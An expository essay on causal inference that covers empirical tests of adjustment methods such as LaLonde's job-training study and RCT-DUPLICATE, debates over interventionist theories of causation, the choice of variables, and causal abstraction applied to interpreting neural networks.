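Causal graphs can prevent this sort of mistake only if researchers draw them carefully and then follow them in the analysis. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders in applied health* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using a causal graph. Of these, 38% did not make the graph available to readers, and only 21% stated which causal effect they were trying to estimate. About half listed the variables that their graph implied they should adjust for.

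The typical graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows, fewer than half the number possible. Tennant and colleagues point out that omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because an arrow allows for an effect of any size, while a missing arrow rules out even a tiny one. Researchers can often use d-separation to test such omissions, but none of the 234 studies reported checking its graph against the data.

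A newer survey, Deng and Du's *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (2026), examined 72 graphs from four journals. It left out studies whose graph was unavailable, which should have made the results look better. Even so, in 54% of cases the researchers adjusted for different variables from those their own graph called for. Some lacked data on a confounder, and others added variables that the graph gave no reason to include. For about 70% of the graphs, the researchers neither cited nor claimed to have evidence for the arrows. Only three graphs included a collider.

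Neither survey measured how much these lapses changed the studies' results. In the newer survey, only 36% of the graphs came with a statement that the researchers had drawn them while designing the study. Some of the other researchers may have drawn a graph to illustrate an analysis they had already chosen, so counting published graphs probably overstates how much the theory has influenced research.

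### A Nobel prize without graphs

Economists have studied causal questions with great success while hardly using graphs. David Card won half of the 2021 Nobel prize in economics, and Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens shared the other half, for their work on natural experiments. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes natural experiments as real-life situations that resemble randomized experiments.

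For example, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey with those in eastern Pennsylvania and found that the increase had no effect on employment. Most economists had expected job losses.

Angrist and Krueger used birth dates to estimate how much schooling raises earnings. American men born in the 1930s earned about 7% more for each extra year of schooling, but this might have been because talented people studied longer. Children born in the same calendar year started school together and could leave at a certain age, usually 16 or 17, so those born early in the year could leave with less schooling. Men born in the first quarter did have slightly less schooling than men born in the last quarter, and they earned less. From these two differences, Angrist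 and Krueger estimated that an extra year of schooling raises earnings by 9%.

If talent explained part of the original 7%, the true effect should have been smaller, not larger. Angrist and Imbens later showed that the 9% applies only to people whose schooling depended on the leaving rule. People who were always going to university don't contribute to the estimate, because their birthday didn't affect when they left.

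We can easily draw a graph of this study, with arrows from birthday to schooling, from schooling to earnings, and from talent to both schooling and earnings. But the effect of schooling is not identifiable from that graph alone, so we can't derive the 9% with the do-calculus. As with treatment lotteries, the estimate also relies on an assumption about individuals that the graph can't represent.

In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, Imbens (2019) prefers potential outcomes for problems like this, but thinks graphs should have had more influence in economics than they have. He finds no substantial empirical examples in the main books about graphs, however, and says their toy models can look like "a set of solutions in search of problems". Economists do borrow methods when they see good examples. For instance, psychologists had been comparing people just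 above and just below a cut-off, such as an exam mark, since the early 1960s, and economists took up the method in the early 2000s after several studies showed that it was useful.

### A job programme with a known answer

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether economists' methods could reproduce the result of an experiment. The National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, chosen by lottery. The men included former addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. In LaLonde's sample, the experiment showed that training raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886 and women's by $851.

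LaLonde then replaced the experimental control group with people from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment might have. Imbens and Xu (2024) describe the result in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. LaLonde tried seven regression models with several comparison groups, and many of the estimates implied that training had greatly reduced earnings. A model's fit to the data was little help in choosing one that matched the experimental result.

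In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion using some of the same data. They studied the men whose 1974 earnings were also known, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. They estimated each man's probability of being in the programme from his recorded characteristics, and compared participants only with survey members who had similar probabilities. Their estimates were close to the experimental one.

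Imbens and Xu repeated the analysis with modern methods, including machine learning. With the first survey, several estimates were close to the experimental estimate of $1,794, although the raw difference in earnings was −$8,497. With the second survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After Imbens and Xu removed people who had no good match, the estimates were closer to one another, but those for the second survey were negative, while the corresponding experimental estimate was $306. The margins of error were large enough that this difference could have been due to chance. Most of the estimates were also negative for LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks earnings for 1974.

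Imbens and Xu used the same methods to estimate the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began, when the true effect must be zero. The experimental estimates were close to zero, but every estimate that used the surveys was large and negative. This suggests that participants differed from similar-looking survey members in some way that nobody recorded, such as perseverance. It doesn't prove that the main estimates were wrong, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings and this check can't. But the close match to $1,794 may have been partly luck, and a researcher without the experiment couldn't have known which survey to trust.

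### Thirty-two drug trials

The RCT-DUPLICATE project ran a larger test with drugs. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the project's attempts to reproduce 32 randomized trials using American insurance records. For each trial, the researchers looked for patients who met its entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and publicly registered their plan before looking at the outcomes.

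In the LEADER trial of a diabetes drug, for example, patients on the drug had heart attacks and similar events at 0.87 times the rate of the comparison group. The insurance records gave a ratio of 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after. Judging by the published figures, matching moved the estimate closer to the trial's result in 21 of the 30 trials with a combined result from the databases, and further away in 8.

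Across all the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. The database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval for 66% of them. Even the estimate from an exact repeat of a trial, with as many patients, would fall within the first trial's interval only about 83% of the time.

The results were better for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely, with a correlation of 0.93 and 88% of estimates inside the interval. For the other 16, the figures were 0.53 and 50%. In the IMPACT trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, the ratio was 0.85, compared with 1.13 in the database. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual medicines when it began, which can cause flare-ups. Patients in ordinary care don't normally do this, so the trial and the database measured somewhat different effects.

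However, the researchers defined a close imitation only after meeting these difficulties, and they had selected all 32 trials for being feasible to imitate. Even a close imitation could give a different result from its trial. The ONTARGET trial found almost no difference between two blood-pressure treatments, with a ratio of 1.01, but the database gave 0.83. The gap is too large to be explained by chance alone, and an unrecorded confounder may have caused it.

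Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, extended the comparison to 106 pairs of trials and imitations, including 29 from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was only 0.58 overall but 0.83 for the 62 close imitations, so the benefit of imitating a trial closely doesn't seem to be limited to the first project. Some failures had obvious causes. In two studies that used veterans' records, about 99% of patients were men, compared with 66% in the original trials. But Wang and colleagues' final statistical model, which used features of the studies' design and patients, explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

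These 106 imitations all came after the trials had published their results, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so researchers could have left unsuccessful attempts unpublished or adjusted their methods until the answers matched. RCT-DUPLICATE avoided this problem for two trials by making its predictions before the results were public. It predicted 0.91 for one trial, which found 0.98, and 1.35 for the other, which found 1.28. The second trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so a wide range of predictions would have been consistent with its result.

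### Could any result count against the theory?

Most of these failures can be explained without revising the theory. LaLonde's comparison groups differed from the participants in ways the surveys didn't record, and some participants had no counterpart in the surveys. Insurance records don't show which drugs a patient took in hospital, so some of the database analyses started too late. The theory already implies that adjustment can fail in such cases.

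It is too easy for supporters to credit the theory when an adjusted estimate matches the trial and blame a hidden confounder when it doesn't. But no trial can refute the adjustment formula itself, because it is a theorem about what follows if the graph is right. Similarly, a surveyor who finds that a triangle's angles don't add up to 180 degrees hasn't refuted Euclid's proof, but may have discovered that the ground is curved.

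Experiments can test whether the theory's assumptions describe real systems. If changing one part of a well-understood machine kept altering how unrelated parts worked, however carefully we described the change, the do-operator would be little use for predicting what that machine does. Physicists have already found that entangled particles fit the theory badly, because they seem to violate Reichenbach's common-cause principle, which structural causal models with independent background factors imply. Nothing similar has turned up in medicine or economics, where hidden confounders are a much more ordinary explanation for a wrong answer.

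The theory could also be true but unhelpful if researchers can't tell when its assumptions hold. The evidence on this is mixed. Studies that closely imitated drug trials usually gave the right answer, but the job-training estimates depended heavily on the choice of survey. A check like the one on 1975 earnings can reveal a problem in advance, and it can also support the researchers' assumptions. Imbens and Xu found such support when they applied a similar check to a study of lottery winners, whose earnings were on record for six years before they won.

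These tests provide less evidence about graphs than about adjustment in general. RCT-DUPLICATE matched patients on risk factors for the outcome that were also related to the choice of drug. A similar rule of thumb can go wrong in Pearl's example about body weight, but this approach worked well for most of the trials that the researchers could imitate closely. Tennant and colleagues say that researchers still dispute whether drawing a graph makes estimates more accurate. Researchers could test this by giving many teams the same records before a trial reports its results, randomly assigning half the teams to draw a graph first, and seeing which half's estimates come closer to the trial's result.

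## Interventionist theories of causation and the charge of circularity

A drug trial measures what happens to patients when somebody changes their treatment. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that causal claims in general are about such changes: X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Critics object that interventionist theories like this are circular, because they use intervention to explain causation, and intervening on something means causing it to change.

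### Four conditions on pushing a needle

Only some ways of changing X fairly test whether X causes Y. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, lists four conditions that an intervention must meet. The barometer example shows the purpose of each condition. As before, suppose the air pressure drops on 20% of days, and a storm occurs on 60% of those days and 5% of the others.

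- The intervention must be the only thing that determines X. If somebody just taps the needle, it will still mostly follow the air pressure, and low readings will still go with storms. They have to hold the needle in place.
- The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Somebody who lowered the needle by lowering the air pressure over the whole region would bring on storms, but not by means of the needle.
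- Nothing that affects Y by another route may cause the intervention. If an experimenter watches a second barometer and pushes the needle down whenever the pressure is low, storms will follow 60% of the pushes.
- The intervention must leave Y's other causes as they were. The 2003 version of this condition requires the intervention to be statistically independent of those causes, so pushing the needle on days that merely happen to have low pressure doesn't count either.

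A coin toss each morning could decide whether to fix the needle low or high. This meets all four conditions. A storm then follows on 16% of days whether the needle is low or high, so the needle doesn't cause storms. An intervention doesn't require a person, so a falling branch could also count as one if it met the same conditions.

Woodward also has to deal with effects that cancel out. Suppose exercise burns 300 calories a day but makes a person hungry enough to eat 300 more. Changing how much they exercise has no overall effect on their weight, yet exercise does affect their weight in an obvious sense. Woodward calls X a direct cause of Y if changing X would change Y while other interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. Exercise meets this condition because it would lower the person's weight if their diet stayed the same.

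### Defining causes by causes

All four conditions are about what causes what. To apply them to the needle, we have to know that the hand moves the needle, that the coin doesn't affect the weather, and that nothing that causes storms also controls the coin. According to the theory, each of these is a further fact about interventions, and those interventions must meet causal conditions of their own. Someone who didn't already know what "cause" meant could therefore never learn it by following the definitions. Woodward concedes that critics who called such theories circular had "in one important sense understated their case".

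A reductive definition would avoid circularity by using only concepts more basic than causation. *Non-Reductive Conceptual Analysis* takes David Lewis's theory, which relies on the possible worlds most like ours, as the standard example. Lewis ranks worlds by criteria that don't officially mention causes, such as how closely their facts match ours and whether they avoid large violations of natural law. Woodward suspects that the ranking works because it picks out roughly the relationships that hold under interventions.

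Woodward's main reply is that the definition of an intervention relies on other causal facts but not on the one in question. When a coin toss decides where someone sets a barometer's needle by hand, we can check that the hand moves the needle and that the toss doesn't depend on the air pressure, without knowing whether the needle causes storms. If we couldn't, nobody would learn from experiments, because they would have to know the result before they could tell whether the experiment was a good one. This answers the charge that the theory assumes the causal claim it is used to test. The theory would still not help someone who had no causal concepts, and Woodward doesn't claim that it would.

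Woodward also argues that a theory can be informative without being reductive. Suppose a gardener doesn't water a plant and it dies. Some philosophers say that a cause must pass energy or something similar to its effect, so the gardener's failure to act can't have caused the death. Woodward's theory implies that it did, because watering the plant would have saved it. Since his theory conflicts with a rival about this case, it isn't empty.

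Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, agrees that Woodward's definitions are informative but argues that nobody could use them to discover a cause. We would need an intervention on the hand to establish that the hand moves the needle, then another intervention to establish that the first was one, and so on without end. In practice, experimenters stop at something they already believe, such as that coins don't affect the weather. Baumgartner thinks this can't solve the problem for Woodward's version, and recommends either leaving causation undefined or defining it without interventions. But he also says that every available method of causal inference relies on prior causal knowledge or assumptions. The regress seems to leave Woodward's definition, like Cartwright's rule, useful to people who already have some causal knowledge.

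### Bottled water and heart disease

Woodward defined causes relative to a set of variables. In 2007 the philosopher Michael Strevens objected that this makes the facts about causation depend on who draws the diagram. Woodward answered that his definition specifies when a particular set of variables correctly represents X as a cause, and that X is a cause without qualification if at least one set does so.

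According to *Interventionism Defended* (McCain, 2015), Strevens pointed out that Woodward's answer works only if adding variables to a model never removes a cause. Suppose a careless experimenter gets people to drink more bottled water by feeding them salty food, which also hardens their arteries. If the model contains only bottled water and heart disease, it omits the salt's effect on the arteries, so the salty food counts as an intervention and bottled water counts as a cause of heart disease. Adding the arteries to the model exposes the mistake, but by Woodward's answer bottled water is still a cause, because it counts as one relative to the first set of variables.

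McCain defends Woodward and argues that Strevens's examples fail. It seems natural to say that the salty food was never an intervention, since it hardens arteries whether or not anybody lists them. But then "no other route" has to mean no other route in the world, so the definition of an unqualified cause uses the notion it is meant to define. Strevens doubted that such a definition would solve the problem. Woodward can therefore avoid making causation relative, provided he accepts the circularity, as he was already willing to do. In *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, he presents the theory as a contribution to methodology rather than an account of what causation ultimately is.

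### Three other starting points

In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to avoid the circularity. They said that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. From an early age, everybody has experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Menzies and Price thought people could learn what "bringing about" means from this experience, much as they learn "red" by being shown red things.

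However, a free action can still be a misleading test of causation. The experimenter who watches a second barometer pushes the needle freely, and storms follow even though the needle doesn't cause them. The theory also has to cover causes that nobody can control, such as the friction between continental plates that led to the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Menzies and Price replied that seismologists can manipulate simulations that resemble the real plates. Woodward objects that small models often leave out processes that matter at full size. The simulation would have to resemble the plates in its causes, which makes the theory circular because it was supposed to explain causation.

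Critics also complained that the theory makes causation depend on humans. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, answers by comparing causation to colour. Sunsets were red before anyone could see them, even though our concept of red depends on our eyes. He would now give up the reductive aim and explain how creatures like us came to think in causal terms. That explanation requires our ancestors to have been agents, but not to have had a concept of agency.

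He still thinks that causation depends on a point of view, as being a foreigner does. People on each side of a border call those on the other side foreigners, and neither group is mistaken. Similarly, agents who experienced time in the opposite direction would swap our causes and effects. He may be right about where the concept comes from, but a researcher who wants to know whether a drug works still needs something like Woodward's conditions.

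Pearl avoids the circle by leaving direct causation undefined and defining interventions in terms of his structural equations. An arrow from X to Y means that Y "listens to" X, or mathematically, that Y is a function of X. Pearl says this meaning doesn't depend on whether anyone can manipulate X. Heckerman objects in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that we must already understand cause and effect to recognize that a real action changes only one equation. That is true, but it makes Pearl's theory difficult to apply rather than circular.

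Schenone's *Causality* (2017) starts from a decision maker's preferences. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage had shown that a person whose choices between bets satisfy certain axioms acts as if they assigned probabilities to events. Schenone adds choices between policies, which force some variables to take particular values and leave the others alone.

For example, a statistician called Alex will bet that a man with a college degree earns over $100,000 a year, but not that a man with only a high-school degree does. Alex believes graduates earn more only because able people tend both to get degrees and to earn more. If a policy fixed everybody's ability, forcing people to get degrees wouldn't change Alex's bets about their earnings. So for Alex, education does not cause earnings. In general, one variable causes another for a decision maker if forcing the first to a value, with all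 other variables held fixed, changes their bets about the second.

Schenone proves that the decision maker's preferences satisfy a set of axioms exactly when a unique causal graph represents them. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The decision maker can compare bets under any policy, including ones that nobody could carry out.
- The variables include every possible common cause, even if only as a placeholder for unknown ones.
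- Every combination of values has some chance of occurring.
- No variable causes itself, even indirectly.
- A cause always gives some information about its direct effect, whatever else the decision maker has observed or forced. This rules out the exercise example, where the two effects cancel exactly.
- Two variables that don't directly cause each other are independent once the decision maker knows the direct causes of both. A related axiom covers cases where knowing fewer causes is enough.

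Pearl's formulas need one more axiom: once all of a variable's direct causes have particular values, it doesn't matter whether somebody observed those values or imposed them.

Many of these are familiar assumptions about causal graphs, restated as rules for betting. The theorem is useful because it shows what people commit themselves to when they use one graph to represent both causes and correlations. But it doesn't establish whether the graph is true. Schenone calls the definition "entirely subjective", so if someone would bet on a storm after forcing the needle down, their graph has an arrow from needle to storm. The derivation also assumes that the decision maker understands what it means to force a variable to a value, so it relies on the idea of an intervention from the start.

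### Causes that nobody can change separately

Other critics doubt that the interventions are always possible. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended the motto "no causation without manipulation". On his view, a drug can have an effect on a patient because the same patient could either take it or not. He thought that nobody could assign race or sex to a person in this way, so claims about their effects had no clear meaning.

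In De Lara's hiring example, only 1 of the 3 points that men gained came from treating equally experienced men and women differently. A researcher could measure that 1 point by changing the name on an application. The other 2 points depend on the candidate's earlier career, and it is unclear how much of a person's life we should imagine changing. Holland's motto is a good reason to say which change we mean, but it doesn't rule out effects of discrimination, because employers can react to a name and researchers can change names.

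The motto would be too strong if it required an intervention that somebody could carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any object massive enough to move the moon would probably pull on the oceans too, which breaks Woodward's second condition. He counts the moon as a cause anyway, because we can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would differ if only the moon's pull changed. By contrast, he doubts that being a raven causes a bird to be black, since we have no coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten. A claim about the genes that control the bird's colour would be clearer.

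Cartwright objects that many systems don't let us change one mechanism at a time. In the title of her 2001 paper "Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail", modularity is the property that each mechanism can change without altering the rest. One of her examples is a carburettor, the part of an older car engine that mixes fuel with air. The relationships inside it are plainly causal, but several of them depend on the shape of its chamber, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to alter one relationship alters others as well.

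This is a serious problem for a theory on which intervening means replacing a mechanism. However, Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied "soft" interventions, which add an influence on X that is unrelated to its usual causes and leave those causes in place. For example, researchers can give people random amounts of money on top of their normal income, and an engineer could add a little extra fuel without reshaping the chamber. Such an intervention relaxes Woodward's first condition but can still reveal what the fuel does. The engineer could not use the result to predict how a redesigned carburettor would behave, so Cartwright's warning still applies to anyone planning a redesign.

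### How geometry manages without defining a point

A formalization can succeed, at least as mathematics, without defining its basic terms in simpler ones. Euclid defined a point as "that which has no part", but his proofs never use this definition. In 1899 the mathematician David Hilbert left "point" and "line" undefined and gave axioms that relate them, such as that exactly one line passes through any two points. The theorems follow from the axioms, and the lack of simpler definitions is not considered a failure of geometry. Proofs about the do-calculus likewise take arrows and interventions as given, and this does not make them less valid.

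To apply a formal theory, someone has to decide what its terms refer to. Hilbert is said to have remarked that his axioms of geometry could equally be about tables, chairs and beer mugs, as long as these stood in the right relations to one another. A surveyor therefore has to decide what counts as a point on the ground, such as the tip of a peg. Similarly, an experimenter has to decide which real events count as interventions, and neither Pearl's equations nor Schenone's axioms settle this. Woodward's conditions help because they rule out the salty food and the experimenter with the second barometer. They can do this even though they contain the word "cause", just as instructions for placing a peg can use the word "straight".

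The surveyor does have an advantage, because anyone can see where a peg is. To tell whether a push on the needle counts as an intervention, we have to know what else affects the push and the weather, and that can be as hard to find out as whether the needle causes storms.

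## Choosing variables and moving between levels of description

Doctors used to tell patients to lower their total cholesterol, a sum that includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which tends to go with a lower risk. Suppose that each unit of LDL adds 2 to a patient's risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. A diet that raises total cholesterol by 10 units then adds 20 to the score if the whole increase is LDL, but subtracts 10 if it is all HDL. The effect of total cholesterol is therefore undefined unless we specify how much of the change comes from each kind.

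### An ambiguous intervention

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a version with probabilities. In their imaginary population, the risk of heart disease is:

| | Low LDL | High LDL |
|---|---|---|
| Low HDL | 40% | 80% |
| High HDL | 10% | 30% |

Total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of the two kinds is high. Of the people with a medium total, 61% get heart disease, because most of them have high LDL. But if a drug moves everybody to a medium total, the rate will be 80% if the drug leaves LDL high and 10% if it leaves the other kind high.

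A randomized trial of one such drug would give a single figure, and the results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on heart disease. Something like this may have happened in studies of diet. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017), some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found that it increased it.

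The ambiguity depends on which effect we are studying. If the risk of heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, every way of reaching a medium total would give the same risk. Setting the total to medium could still have an ambiguous effect on another disease that only HDL causes. HDL may also be too coarse a variable, since several drugs that raised it failed to prevent heart attacks.

### Two particles, described twice

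Total cholesterol throws information away, because we can't recover the two kinds from their sum. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows that a change of variables can cause trouble even when it loses nothing. Take a population of pairs of particles, with positions P and Q that are independent and each have a variance of 1. The obvious graph has no arrow between P and Q. Now suppose somebody describes the same pairs with two other variables:

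C = 2P + Q

D = P + 2Q

We can recover the positions from C and D, since P = (2C − D)/3 and Q = (2D − C)/3. But C and D have a correlation of 0.8. An investigator who knew only C and D would look for an arrow between them or a hidden common cause, and would be wrong either way. P and Q are not common causes of C and D, because both pairs of variables describe the same facts at the same moment.

If the original variables do have an arrow between them, mixing them in this way can turn the arrow into a loop, so that each new variable depends on the other. Spirtes knew of no reliable method for discovering graphs with both loops and correlations of this kind, although the graph in the original variables may be as simple as A → B.

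The algebra gives no reason to treat P and Q, rather than C and D, as the real variables. If the particles are at 2 and 3, an experimenter can move the first to 0 and leave the second alone, which changes C from 7 to 3 and D from 8 to 6. To change C from 7 to 3 without changing D, the experimenter would have to move both particles. But in terms of C and D, moving one particle looks like the complicated action, because it changes both variables. The reason to favour P and Q is that the particles are in different places. As Spirtes points out, this reason doesn't apply to variables such as national income and inflation, which don't have separate locations. A drug could also quite naturally change total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two kinds.

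### Criteria for good variables

Woodward took up the problem in "The Problem of Variable Choice" (2016), which suggests several criteria. Among them are:

- Interventions on a variable should have unambiguous effects on the others. Total cholesterol fails this.
- It should be possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. This rules out a model that contains total cholesterol as well as LDL and HDL, because nobody can raise the total while holding its parts fixed.
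- The graph should have few arrows.
- The causal relationships should be stable, so that they still hold when background conditions change.

The criteria can conflict. Splitting cholesterol into two kinds removes an ambiguity but adds arrows to the graph, and there is no formula for weighing the ambiguity against the extra arrows.

Some researchers would relax the second criterion. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) lets a model contain variables tied together by definition, such as a patient's temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Suppose the patient gets heatstroke at 40°C. If a modeller sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the equation that normally determines the Celsius variable may give a value other than 40. The modeller can therefore disconnect the Celsius variable from its usual causes without choosing a value for it. The conversion formula then sets it to 40, and the patient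 gets heatstroke.

### Starting from possibilities

Woodward's criteria help us choose between variables that somebody has already thought of. In "Finite Factored Sets" (2021), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant instead starts from a bare list of possibilities. A variable is any way of sorting the possibilities into groups. A set of variables are "factors" of the list if each combination of their values picks out exactly one possibility.

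Suppose a noisy telegraph line carries yes-or-no messages, and we have records from both ends but don't know which end does the sending:

| | Right end: yes | Right end: no |
|---|---|---|
| Left end: yes | 72% | 8% |
| Left end: no | 2% | 18% |

The two records are correlated, and a graph with an arrow in either direction fits them. But we can define a third variable, whether the records disagree. They disagree 10% of the time regardless of what the left record is, but 3% of the time when the right record is yes and 31% when it is no. Disagreement is therefore independent of the left record but not of the right one.

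This suggests taking the left record and the disagreement as the factors. Garrabrant defines a variable's history as the smallest set of factors that determines it. The left record's history is just itself, while the right record's history includes both factors. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, so the left record comes first and the left end is the sender.

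Garrabrant proved that the histories of two variables share no factors exactly when the variables are independent under every assignment of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. To reason backwards from data, we have to assume that an independence we observe is not a coincidence. If the line garbled 10% of yeses and 11% of noes, the independence would disappear and we could not infer the direction. The theory also requires someone to supply the list of possibilities, and it defines an order in time but not an intervention. It does show that a variable nobody thought to record can carry the evidence about direction.

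### Two routes to the same answer

Once we have chosen variables for a detailed model, we may still want a coarser one. A causal abstraction is a mapping from the detailed model to the coarser one that preserves the effects of interventions. On Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, it has two parts. The map τ (tau) translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, and the map ω (omega) translates each allowed intervention. For every allowed intervention i, we must have:

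τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model

Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. In probabilistic models, the result is the distribution over outcomes.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters and two advertisements for a proposal. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The coarse model has only the advertisements, the number of yes votes in each group, and the winner.

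Suppose a campaign runs the first advertisement, and 20, 12 and 19 members of the three groups then vote yes. Adding up the individual votes gives these group totals and a win for the proposal, with 51 votes. Running the advertisement in the coarse model must give the same totals and the same winner. We can also fix all 33 votes in a group. If 20 of them are yes, this translates into setting the group's total to 20, whichever 20 people they are. But fixing a single person's vote has no translation, because the group's total could still be almost anything, so the modeller has to leave that intervention off the list.

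Total cholesterol fails the test. With 100 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, the risk score is 2 × 100 − 50 = 150. With 50 units of LDL and 100 of HDL, it is 2 × 50 − 100 = 0. Both interventions set the total to 150, so no equation that calculates risk from the total can give both scores. If LDL and HDL each added 2 per unit, both scores would be 300 and the total would be a good variable.

### Why Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition

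Beckers and Halpern found that unrelated models could satisfy Rubenstein and colleagues' definition. Suppose a model of the tides and a model of a bank account each have only one background state with nonzero probability, and neither allows any interventions. Mapping every state of the tides to the one actual state of the bank account then satisfies the definition, and so does a similar map from the bank account to the tides. To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern first required a match for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background variables, so that a convenient choice of distribution can't hide a difference between the models.

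The separate map for interventions was another loophole. Suppose that in one model a switch controls a lamp, and we may set only the switch. In another model the two are unconnected, and we may only set them together, both on or both off. If ω translates "turn on the switch" as "turn on the switch and the lamp", the results always match, and each model counts as an abstraction of the other. Beckers and Halpern closed this loophole by deriving ω from τ. They also required every coarse state to correspond to at least one detailed state, so that the coarse model couldn't contain extra machinery with no counterpart in the detailed one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives further examples of strange maps that pass the 2017 test, including one that passes even when the coarse model loses a causal relationship.

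Beckers and Halpern then defined two stricter relations. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the coarse model must have a counterpart in the detailed model. In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable must also have a separate cluster of detailed variables, as each group total does in the voting example.

Beckers and Halpern kept the weaker definition because some sensible descriptions fail the strict ones. For instance, we might describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves overlap, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be too. We can set both counts together, to compatible values, but we can't set either one separately. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, given a few minor technical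 conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

These rules exclude many bad maps, but they don't limit how complicated a map can be. This has become a practical problem in research on artificial neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer. Researchers can read and change all these numbers, so they can treat the network as a detailed causal model and ask whether some algorithm is an abstraction of it.

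Suppose we think a network adds three digits by adding the first two, then adding the third to the result. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. We then repeat the run on 1, 2, 3, but replace the part of the network's state that supposedly holds the sum of the first two digits with its value from the other run. If we are right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

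Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers first redescribe a layer's numbers with new variables and then swap one or more of those variables. They usually use only weighted sums, like C and D in the particle example. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the redescription can be any reversible function.

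They proved that, under some mild conditions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Each layer must have a different state for each input and, for each output, at least one state that leads to it. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. The theorem covers only interventions that replace values with those from other runs. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the layer's state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select a state that makes the network give that output.

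Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. After training, it was right more than 99% of the time. With weighted sums, the swaps were much less accurate in the third layer for two candidate algorithms, which earlier researchers could take as a clue to where the network did the computation. With more flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so that clue disappeared. Flexible maps also achieved over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random settings.

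The other main task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to". Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million and 410 million learned the task. Yet the researchers found maps with 100% accuracy for untrained models of every size. An untrained model contains no learned algorithm for choosing the name, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

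A third algorithm for the equality task stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger map would have done better. More importantly, maps trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with new names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and such a map may be little more than a memorized table. Testing on new sentences with the old names did not expose this problem, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard.

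Another safeguard is to allow only maps that are weighted sums. In the largest model, these simple maps worked well only after the model had learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and some networks seem to store information in ways that weighted sums can't capture. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the simple maps in this case but say they can't formally justify the preference.

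### Testing and learning abstractions

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested whether measures of explanation quality can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They built ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations, then altered either the system or its explanation so that the two no longer matched. Of more than thirty measures, only causal ones reliably distinguished the matching explanations from the mismatched ones, and only if they also checked the variables that the explanation left out. An explanation may leave out most of a system's variables, so this check is needed to confirm that changing them makes no difference. The researchers' own measure, which includes the check, passed every test, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 sampled interventions.

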